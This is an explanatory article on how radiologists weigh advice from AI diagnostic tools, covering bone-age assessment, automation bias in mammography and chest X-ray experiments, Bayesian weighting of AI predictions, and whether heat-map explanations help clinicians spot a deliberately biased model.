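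The AI alone outperformed each of the six radiologists who used it. All six appear to have relied on it too little, including the juniors who supposedly relied on it too much.

A simple formula shows how far a reader should move towards a tool's estimate. If the two make independent errors and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best combination gives the tool this weight:

weight on the tool = σ²(reader) ÷ (σ²(reader) + σ²(tool))

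Here σ is the root mean square error, an average that counts large errors more heavily. In Taipei, σ is about 0.36 years for the tool and 0.74 years for Mid-level 1, the most accurate reader without AI, so the tool's weight is 0.81. If this radiologist thinks a child's bone age is 10 and the tool gives 11, the best answer is about 10.8. Weighting the readings this way would reduce the error to 0.32 years, only slightly better than copying the tool. Mid-level 1's actual error with AI was 0.61 years.

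*Artificial intelligence-assisted interpretation of bone age radiographs improves accuracy and decreases variability* reports an earlier experiment in which six pediatric radiologists read 280 X-rays. The root mean square error was 0.60 years for the AI alone and 0.66 for the unaided readers. With the AI's help, the readers' error was 0.51, lower than either. Because the AI and the unaided readers were about equally accurate, moving halfway toward the AI's estimate would have been nearly ideal and could in theory have reduced the error to about 0.45.

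Less experienced readers seem to give answers close to the tool's, however researchers present it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Bone Age Assessment to Improve the Accuracy and Consistency*, asked nine doctors in Beijing to assess each X-ray themselves, then look at the AI report and correct their answer. The doctors used a Chinese method that scores individual bones, and some of the researchers worked for the AI's developer. The AI alone was off by an average of 0.33 years.

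| Doctors | Error without AI (years) | Error with AI (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Mid-level | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Senior | 0.40 | 0.33 |

*Clinical application of artificial intelligence in longitudinal image analysis of bone age* examined children with growth hormone deficiency. The readings with and without AI were of different children, so the comparison is slightly weaker than the one in Taipei. With AI, the senior readers' average error fell by about a month, and after their corrections it was almost the same as the tool's own. A junior reader's average error fell from 2.27 years to 0.49. The AI alone also scored 0.49, so this reader probably accepted nearly all of its answers, which was the right choice for someone whose error without it averaged more than two years.

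### Who decides the right bone age?

All these calculations treat the reference standard as the truth. In Taipei, that standard was the average of readings by a pediatric radiologist and a pediatric endocrinologist (a specialist in children's hormones), each with more than 35 years of experience. A senior radiologist and a senior endocrinologist, quite possibly the same two people, had labelled the local X-rays used to train the AI.

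The tool may therefore have learned these experts' habits. If, for example, the two of them tend to read bone ages three months older than most radiologists do, a tool trained on their answers would copy the habit and be scored as correct. A radiologist who reads like most others would be scored as three months too low, and overriding the tool would count as an error even if the radiologist's number was just as good.

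The effect is limited because local X-rays made up only about an eighth of the training images, and the rest came from an American collection labeled by other readers. A shared tendency to read ages a few months too high or too low also could not explain why a reader was off by more than a year. The tool was probably more accurate than the radiologists on these X-rays, but by less than the difference in their scores.

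A reference standard also contains ordinary human inconsistency, and the number of experts behind it changes the tool's score. Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, give the root mean square error of the bone-age tool BoneXpert as 0.63 years against a single reader and 0.45 against the average of six. If readers' errors are independent, averaging six of them divides the variance of their error by six. Writing t for the tool's own error and r for a single reader's:

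- t² + r² = 0.63²
- t² + r²/6 = 0.45²

Solving these gives about 0.40 years for the tool and 0.48 for a single reader. These estimates are rough because the two scores may come from different sets of X-rays. They support Thodberg and colleagues' claim that the tool is more accurate than a human reader, though by a smaller margin than the raw scores might suggest.

By the same estimate, a four-reader average like the one in Eng's trial has an error of about 0.24 years. So even a radiologist who gave the correct bone age every time would have been scored as more than two months off on average.

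More experts would reduce this noise but not remove a bias they all share. In Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*, Rubin says that some AI may already be better than radiologists, and that studies scoring it against radiologists could never show this. He wants developers to train AI on large databases to make forecasts that matter to patients. One candidate is adult height, which doctors already predict using bone age. A height forecast can be checked against the patient's actual adult height, regardless of how any radiologist read the X-ray.

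### What BoneXpert's customers say they do

The Danish company Visiana launched BoneXpert in 2009 to replace the radiologist's bone-age rating completely. The software estimates a separate age for each bone in the hand and wrist. It discards a bone that looks unlike those it was trained on, or whose age is too far from the average of the long bones (the limit is 2.4 years in children over seven and lower in younger ones). If at least eight bones remain, it averages their ages. Otherwise it rejects the X-ray, which happens about 3% of the time in the researchers' own practice.

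Thodberg and colleagues asked 282 European radiologists who used BoneXpert how they worked with it, and 97 replied. The lead author works for Visiana, everyone surveyed was a customer, and satisfied customers may have been more likely to answer. All but one of the 97 said they would recommend the product. They could choose more than one answer to the question of whether they would let the tool take over bone-age rating completely:

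| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes, this is how we use it today | 33% |
| No, I need to look for signs of disease | 60% |
| No, I want to make sure the bone age is right | 14% |
| I can't, because the law requires a radiologist to see every image | 13% |

Only 17% said they no longer looked at the X-ray, so about half of those who let the tool set the bone age must still have looked at it. A radiologist who trusts the number completely can still have a good reason to look, without repeating the analysis by hand, because BoneXpert measures maturity while the radiologist looks for abnormal bones that might point to a genetic condition such as Turner syndrome.

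Forty percent of respondents said they never changed the tool's estimate, and 43% said they changed it in fewer than one case in 20. At Urbanside, by contrast, the radiologists changed more than two-thirds of their tool's estimates. The hospitals used different tools, and the European figures are what radiologists remembered or chose to report, while Lebovitz observed the Urbanside radiologists in person.

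Readers who never override a tool don't necessarily have calibrated trust in it. If BoneXpert's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.40 to 0.45 years, it will be wrong by more than a year on 1% to 3% of X-rays, or four to eight of the 300 that a typical respondent's department ran each year. A reader who never changes the result accepts all of these errors. But a reader whose own estimates vary by half a year can't easily identify them, and might make several good results worse while trying to correct the bad ones.

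Of the respondents who still kept some control over the rating, 20% said their department's own tests of BoneXpert had earned their trust, compared with 6% of those who had handed control over. Testing may have made them more aware of the software's limits, or cautious departments may both test it and keep control of the rating. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and because the two percentages rest on only 15 people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

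### How much time does it save?

In the survey, the share of radiologists who spent more than two minutes on a bone age fell from 86% before BoneXpert to 21% after. The radiologists estimated these times from memory, sometimes recalling how they had worked years earlier. Eng's trial measured the time and found a saving of 40 seconds per reading. At Urbanside, where a radiologist did at most eight bone ages a day, that would save at most about five minutes a day. Rubin doubted that hospitals with few such examinations could justify buying such a tool.

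Time savings also depend on who is reading. Jeong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Radiologists’ Reading Time*, used a South Korean hospital's computer logs to compare reading times before and after it installed a bone-age tool. The average fell from 22.3 to 17.2 seconds. The hospital's one pediatric radiology specialist sped up from 19.9 to 15.9 seconds, but its two trainees slowed from 33.6 to 38.3.

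Average reading time fell by 5.1 seconds after the tool arrived, but part of that drop occurred because the fast specialist went from reading 83% of the X-rays to 94%. If each reader's share had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by about 2.6 seconds.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the trainees went back to the atlas or the child's records when they were unsure how to use the AI's answer. If so, the AI gave them an extra result to check instead of replacing the manual reading. The trainees also had only a month or two with the tool, while the specialist had a year and grew steadily faster. The researchers discarded any reading longer than 67.5 seconds as a probable interruption, but in some of these the reader may have stopped to compare the AI's answer with the atlas. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the extra five seconds the trainees took made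 their readings more accurate.

### When is an override justified?

A radiologist has good reason to overrule even a more accurate tool when something is visibly wrong with the image. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* describes a 2022 conference study that tested one bone-age model on altered X-rays. The model had performed well on ordinary X-rays from another source. But it made larger errors, and more errors that would have changed a diagnosis, after the researchers made changes such as adjusting the contrast, inverting black and white or adding a left- or right-hand marker.

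A radiologist would notice an inverted X-ray at once and could still read it, but an AI tool may return a number that looks as precise as any other. BoneXpert rejects doubtful images to prevent this, and Thodberg and colleagues say that two competing products lack such a sophisticated check. This is a company's view of its rivals, but a hospital can test it by running a few bad images through any tool it is thinking of buying.

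The evidence on young children is less clear. In Taipei, 147 of the 253 disagreements were about children aged eight or under, including 79 about children aged three or under. Radiologists are also less confident about reading very young children's bones, so more frequent disagreement could mean that the tool is worse at these ages, that the radiologists are, or both. Wang and colleagues report a more useful result, that their tool tended to read too high in young children and too low in older ones. A department that finds a consistent error like this in its own tool can correct for it, which is better than overriding the tool whenever a number looks odd.

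The child's disease also matters. Schön, Meißner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond chronological age*, ran a commercial tool on the X-rays of 1,516 children at a German university hospital and compared its bone-age estimates with radiologists' reports written without AI. The average gap was 6.4 months.

| Reason for the X-ray | Children | Average gap (months) | Same bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopedic, such as a curved spine | 152 | 4.1 | 61% |
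| Genetic or hormonal | 1,179 | 6.6 | 44% |
| Cancer | 185 | 6.7 | 41% |

The tool and the radiologist agreed least on children with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited hormone disorder that can make bones mature early. They gave the same answer for 10 of 37 children, and the tool's estimates averaged seven months younger than the radiologist's.

The radiologists' reports were the reference standard, so a gap between them and the tool doesn't show which was wrong, or that radiologists should override the tool in these children. The radiologists knew each child's age and diagnosis, and someone who expects advanced bones may see them. Thodberg and colleagues mention that some experts think it better to rate bone age without such information. Part of the difference between disease groups may also be due to age, since the orthopedic patients were about three years older than those with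 hormonal disorders and the gap shrank as children got older.

These results give radiologists a reason to look more carefully when a child has a hormone disorder, and they also reveal a weakness in some of the experiments. Wang and colleagues excluded children with hormone disorders or skeletal diseases, who are among those who most often need a bone-age reading. A tool's good score on healthy hands is little help in deciding whether to override it for these children.

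Even a justified override can mislead a doctor who is comparing two X-rays of the same child. Suppose a tool gives a girl's bone age as 8 years and then, 12 months later, as 9. Her doctor would see a normal year's growth. But if the radiologist reading the second X-ray thinks the tool is six months too low and reports 9 years 6 months, her bones appear to have aged 18 months in a year, and the doctor may worry about early puberty. If the tool was also six months too low the first time, her bones have aged only 12 months. The radiologist needs to reread the earlier X-ray before changing the new number.

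## When do radiologists follow wrong advice or disregard right advice?

The bone-age tool in Taipei made few large errors. Researchers test whether radiologists follow bad advice by showing them mammograms or chest X-rays with far more wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. Such experiments measure how radiologists react to wrong suggestions, but not how often these occur at work.

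### Planted errors in mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate each of 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps decide what happens to the patient next. A purported AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

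| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions clearly did harm, but the inexperienced group's drop from 80% to 20% overstates it. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have scored alone. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60%, for example, right suggestions raised its score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Choosing a wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer, since the category may be only one step from the correct one.

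The radiologists had some reason to trust the system. Someone who checked the first 10 suggestions against the images and found them all sensible could reasonably expect about nine in ten later suggestions to be right, but the actual rate was seven in ten.

They also rejected good advice. Of the last 40 mammograms, 28 had right suggestions and 12 had wrong ones. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would read about 22 of the 28 correctly and 2 of the 12. Copying every suggestion would have given 28 correct answers instead of about 25. Inexperienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions, yet they still lost more correct answers by rejecting right suggestions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists did about as well as they would have by copying every suggestion.

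### A good tool and a poor one

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, tested whether 20 chest radiologists and 10 trainees would follow a poor AI tool less often than a good one. (One of the researchers worked for Lunit, a company that sells imaging AI.) Each reader first assessed 120 chest X-rays without AI, 60 of them from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then divided the readers into two equally skilled groups, who read the same X-rays again with AI. One group used an AI trained on the full data set and the other used one trained on a tenth of it, but nobody told the readers that there were two AIs.

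The two tools differed most on images of medium difficulty. The more accurate tool was right on 85% of these and the less accurate one on 45%, according to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023). On easy images they scored 100% and 95%, so a reader who judged the less accurate tool by easy images would have thought it excellent.

Readers with the better AI improved their AUROC from 0.77 to 0.82, while those with the poorer AI stayed at 0.75. Lee and colleagues also counted how often readers changed their original reading to follow the AI, presumably among cases where the two disagreed. Readers did so in 224 of 334 cases (67%) with the better AI and 229 of 386 (59%) with the poorer one, so their trust varied with the AI's accuracy, but not by much. Overall performance with the poorer AI stayed the same despite the 229 changes, so the harmful changes must have roughly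 cancelled out the helpful ones.

RSNA describes one reader from each group. A radiologist with 16 years of experience had called an X-ray normal but changed the reading after the better AI marked a suspicious area. The patient had a 6.8 cm tumour. Another radiologist, with 17 years of experience, had correctly marked a 3 cm cancer but changed the reading after the poorer AI classified the X-ray as normal.

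The weighting formula for bone age shows that an AI tool less accurate than the reader can still improve a reading if it makes different mistakes and the reader gives it a small weight. Chang Min Park, who led the research, concluded that AI helps only when it is at least as accurate as the reader, which is too strong as a general rule. The readers in this experiment, however, deferred to the poorer tool almost as often as to the better one.

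### The same advice from "CHEST-AI" and "Dr. S. Johnson"

In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine doctors diagnosed eight chest X-rays online. Each X-ray came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both were described as having the same expert-level record.

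Participants rated the advice on a seven-point scale that combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. Radiologists rated it about half a point lower when it carried the AI label, while the other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. But the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's final diagnoses. The radiologists followed AI advice much as they followed a colleague's, though a hospital that had only surveyed them might have expected them to resist it.

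Radiologists also rated wrong advice a full point lower than right advice, and doctors in both groups felt less confident about diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. They still accepted much of the bad advice:

| Response to the two wrong proposals | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 28% | 42% |
| Accepted one | 44% | 41% |
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |

By these figures, radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong proposals and the other doctors about 62%. Gaube and colleagues scored any rejection of a wrong proposal as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong, so true accuracy may have been lower.

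Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both wrong proposals "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". Each doctor saw only two wrong proposals, so the results are weak evidence of lasting differences between people. If every radiologist had decided by coin toss, 25% would have accepted both wrong proposals and 25% would have rejected both, which is close to what happened.

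The ratings may have had so little effect because participants saw the proposed diagnosis before forming their own. They may have looked for features that fitted it, whoever it came from. The half-point difference may also have been too small to change a decision. The experiment took 10 to 15 minutes, offered a prize draw as payment and involved no real patients, so some participants may have checked the images less carefully than they would at work.

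### A better reader that did not help

In the largest of these experiments, radiologists instead gave too little weight to a fairly accurate AI. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that provide remote image reading. They released the working paper in July 2023 and last revised it in August 2026. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays.

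The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past Stanford patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. One group never saw the same patient twice. A second group read each patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and a third read every case first without AI and then with it. For the reference standard, a finding counted as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%.

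The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 on the two main findings, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's did not.

When radiologists could see the AI's prediction, the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the reference standard. Access to clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

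The AI had little average effect on radiologists' performance because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a finding a near-zero probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it worsened the judgments of those who had been confident, and usually right, that a finding was absent.

Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but ordinary distrust does not explain why. They had seen 50 examples of its output and read about its accuracy beforehand, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. Gaube's radiologists, by contrast, expressed a lower opinion of AI but followed it anyway.

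### How far should a radiologist move?

To say that a radiologist gave advice too little weight, researchers need a standard for the right weight. Agarwal and colleagues use Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

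The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. If the AI gives a certain output six times as often for patients with pneumonia as for patients without it, that output has a likelihood ratio of 6.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of pneumonia and then sees this output. The initial odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 6 gives new odds of 2.57, which is a probability of 2.57 ÷ 3.57, or 72%.

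A cautious radiologist might give the AI only half weight. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so half weight means adding half the logarithm of 6, which is the same as multiplying the odds by the square root of 6, or 2.45. The new odds are 1.05, a probability of about 51%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights that radiologists actually used, with this formula:

log(new odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

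A reader who judged both pieces of evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI (b) and their own reading (d). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. A radiologist with these weights who started at 30% would move only to about 43%. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-reliance "automation neglect".

Readers who give the AI too little weight lose some of its benefit, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that if this is their only mistake, the AI never makes their decisions worse. If 72% is the right answer, 43% is still better than 30%. Since the AI did make some readings worse, the radiologists must have been making another mistake.

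### Counting the same shadow twice

The 72% calculation assumes that the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. Usually it isn't, because both come from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist estimates a 30% chance of pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI reacts to the same shadow. Across all patients, the AI's output may be six times as common with pneumonia as without. But among patients with a shadow like this one, the AI may react to harmless shadows nearly as often as to pneumonia. If its output is only 1.5 times as common in the patients in this group who have pneumonia as in those who don't, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 39%. Giving the AI full weight would count the shadow twice and raise the estimate to 72%. Even half weight is too much. The low weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated gives 43%, which is nearly right here but would be far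 too low if the AI had found something the radiologist had missed.

Ignoring the overlap can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. The radiologist has seen a suspicious shadow on the X-ray and thinks the chance is 50%. If the AI usually reports 60% or more for a shadow like this, 30% is surprisingly low and should be reassuring. A radiologist who compares 30% only with the 10% average will become more worried instead.

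Agarwal's radiologists seem to have done this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although an ideal reader would have lowered them on average. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent. They then compared the gap between the reported probability and the reference standard with and without AI.

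| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than justified | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, which matches the average result.

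This explanation fits the data much better than two alternatives that Agarwal and colleagues tested, including one in which radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight but allowed correctly for the overlap. However, the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and the reference standard was still expert opinion. They also did not show that radiologists consciously assume independence, since a radiologist who doesn't know what the AI usually reports for such shadows would behave the same way.

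These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment, because radiologists can underweight advice and still change their answer in a close case. With the estimated weights, a radiologist whose probability estimate is 45% moves to 57% after receiving an output with a likelihood ratio of 6, which is enough to change the answer from "probably absent" to "probably present". If the AI is wrong, this looks like over-reliance, even though the radiologist moved much less than the AI's usual accuracy would justify. Dratsch and colleagues recorded only the final category, so they could not see how far the radiologists' estimates moved.

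### Does experience protect a reader?

An average effect near zero could mean that AI makes little difference to anyone, or that it helps some radiologists and harms others. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examines this using data on 140 radiologists from Agarwal's experiment. Because the data are shared, its results are not independent confirmation of that experiment. The study covered 15 findings and measured each radiologist's average error in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

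The AI's effect ranged from increasing error by about 1.3 points to reducing it by about 1.4. Without AI, the radiologists' errors were about 6 to 14 points, so the effect was large enough to matter for some of them.

Yu and colleagues could not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. They combined three characteristics: more than six years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09, a meaningless difference. Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict the benefit either.

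A common statistical error can make AI seem to help the weakest radiologists most. A radiologist who misjudges several difficult X-rays through bad luck will probably do better when rereading them with AI, even if the AI contributes nothing. If researchers use the same X-rays to measure both skill and improvement, they will wrongly credit the AI with this gain. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another. When they used the same patients for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring 0.36 points of improvement. With separate patients, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

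The AI's own errors mattered more. Inaccurate predictions made radiologists perform worse across all findings together and on half of the individual findings.

This finding and the mammogram experiment, in which the very experienced radiologists coped with wrong suggestions better than the others, can both be true. Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy when the advice was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong advice. Imagine a junior radiologist who, over 100 images, accepts six good corrections and five bad ones, and a senior who accepts three good corrections and two bad ones. Each ends up with one more correct answer than before, even though the senior is better at resisting bad advice.

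Experienced radiologists may also do better under wrong advice because they know the right answer more often. Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings, so they could not separate this from resistance to the AI. Gaube found that radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses, but that experience did not significantly predict who would accept wrong advice, which is consistent with this explanation.

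The groups were also quite different. Dratsch had only five very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job. Yu and colleagues had many more participants but divided them at six years of experience, which grouped mid-career radiologists with those close to retirement. They could therefore have missed a benefit that appears only after long practice.

Other research on experience is mixed. *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* (Morton, 2023), the experiment with the good and poor tools, found that experience had no significant effect on how well readers performed with AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a pooled analysis of fracture studies, found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using it, but only after adjusting for the type of image. This result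 doesn't show how much AI changed either group's readings. Experience probably gives some protection against wrong advice, but a hospital can't use it to predict which of its radiologists will benefit from a tool.

Knowing their own limits may guide radiologists better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from AI.

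### Does the pattern hold with newer tools?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that radiologists still follow wrong suggestions, even from commercial AI products. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years of experience. The readers read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's software, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, many more than it normally would.

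On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers found to five or six. The AI had left these cancers unmarked, and readers seem to have taken the missing marks as reassurance, much as Karraz and Shahin predicted. Missing marks did not sway Urbanside's breast radiologists when a spot already worried them, so a missing mark may do more harm when the reader is undecided.

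With AI, the readers did better on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' view that readers may dismiss false alarms. But the software marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35% and one 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without AI, but only two did with AI. The readers may have been following the AI's low scores rather than overruling its marks.

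The 32-point fall may not be entirely due to AI, because everyone read without AI first. A general tendency to call back fewer women in the second round would also have reduced sensitivity and raised specificity. The eye-tracking is only weak evidence that readers inspected the images less carefully with AI. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, though Taib and colleagues' abstract reports this for the false alarms and AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers.

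A 2026 experiment in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, used subtler errors. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it after deciding, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

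Forming an opinion first therefore gave little protection against wrong advice. It may have given none, because the 36% probably includes cases in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category anyway. When readers saw wrong advice first, the least experienced followed it 42% of the time and the most experienced 30%, but each group had only two people. Adding heat maps reduced the rates.

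Commercial AI can also help radiologists look in the right places. Hall (2025) reports on an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara. With it, their AUROC was 4% higher and they looked longer at the areas that contained lesions. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. One of the researchers, Gommers, told RSNA that the risk from wrong suggestions is relatively low because AI now performs about as well as radiologists. That is a fair point about how often AI errs, but hospitals most need radiologists to find the cancers that a good tool misses, and radiologists in the British experiment found far fewer of those cancers with the AI on the screen.

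These newer experiments tested over-reliance more directly than under-reliance. Agarwal and colleagues revised their analysis in 2026, but the readings still come from radiologists using a 2019 model. Radiologists who work with a more accurate product every day may give its advice a weight above 0.26. That would help them more when the product is right, but hurt them more when it is wrong or when its output only reflects the shadow they had already seen.

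## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, radiologists saw the AI's conclusion but little explanation for it. Many clinicians would like one. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI tool generates its output increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI tools are reliable and accurate.

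An explanation can raise clinicians' trust in a tool without improving their decisions. If it makes them more likely to accept any advice, it helps when the tool is right but does harm when it is wrong. To test whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad, researchers have to include some wrong advice and show the same advice with and without an explanation, and few experiments do both.

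### What a clinician may see

The simplest kind of explanation is a box or arrow marking the suspected problem on the image. A heat map colours the areas that most influenced the result. To make one, software commonly calculates how much the tool's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that the map doesn't show what the model detected in the coloured areas. A bright patch over the lower lung could mean pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart. They also cite evidence that some methods produce maps that don't depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

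Other tools show similar past cases, or "prototypes", typical examples of each diagnosis. For example, a clinician might see that a patient's X-ray resembles an earlier one from a patient with pneumonia, much as a radiologist compares an X-ray of a child's hand with the bone-age atlas. The comparison doesn't show which similarities the tool used, or how many patients with similar X-rays had a different condition.

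A tool may also state its confidence as a percentage. This is useful if results marked 90% are right about nine times in ten, but a clinician can't tell that from a single case, and the percentage doesn't explain the result.

Finally, the hospital may explain how the tool works in general, such as which inputs it uses and how much each one counts. Clinicians can learn little from this about an individual patient, but according to *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, it can expose a systematic bias, for example if age or race has an outsized influence.

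Researchers call an explanation of one result "local" and an explanation of the whole tool "global", but they disagree about which label fits similar cases. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* counts them as local, while the researchers who ran the main experiment comparing the two types called their prototypes global.

### The model that mistook old age for pneumonia

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps could help clinicians notice a faulty model. In their 2023 experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing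 of the airways) was to be a cause.

They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The trial's registration, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, of which each clinician met one:

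- The model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
- It always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- It always gave a high likelihood of COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

| AI prediction | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
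| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Heat maps added about 1.5 points to the benefit of the sound model, too little to distinguish from chance given the wide confidence intervals. With the biased model, they recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost, which wasn't significant either (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The experiment doesn't rule out that heat maps undo more than half of the loss, but it gives no good reason to expect it.

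According to The Hospitalist, the biased model did most of its harm by lowering specificity, which is expected because it always predicted that the disease was likely in a certain group.

### Why the odd heat map did not warn them

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team meant the faulty explanations to be obvious. In an image from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the sound model's map covers part of the lung in a patient with pneumonia, while the biased model's map covers the collar bones, chest bones and spine in a patient without it. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age, which it could do from features such as bone density, and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia.

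To use this as a warning, a clinician had to know that the colours marked the areas that had influenced the prediction, notice that the lungs were mostly uncoloured, and conclude that the model had no good evidence of pneumonia. Nothing on the screen mentioned age. The image filter would have been even harder to recognise, because a filter presumably affects the whole X-ray and a heat map can only mark particular areas.

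Even a clinician who took all these steps would have learned only that the model's reason was bad. The patient might still have had pneumonia, which is common in people over 80. It would have been sensible for clinicians to return to their own judgment, which would have restored accuracy to about 73%. But someone who has just read "pneumonia, high likelihood" may find it hard to ignore when looking at the X-ray.

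The participants were clinicians who treat patients, and probably few of them had worked with such maps. Radiologists or AI specialists might have done better. The average scores don't show how many clinicians noticed that the maps were odd, and some may have noticed but accepted the prediction anyway.

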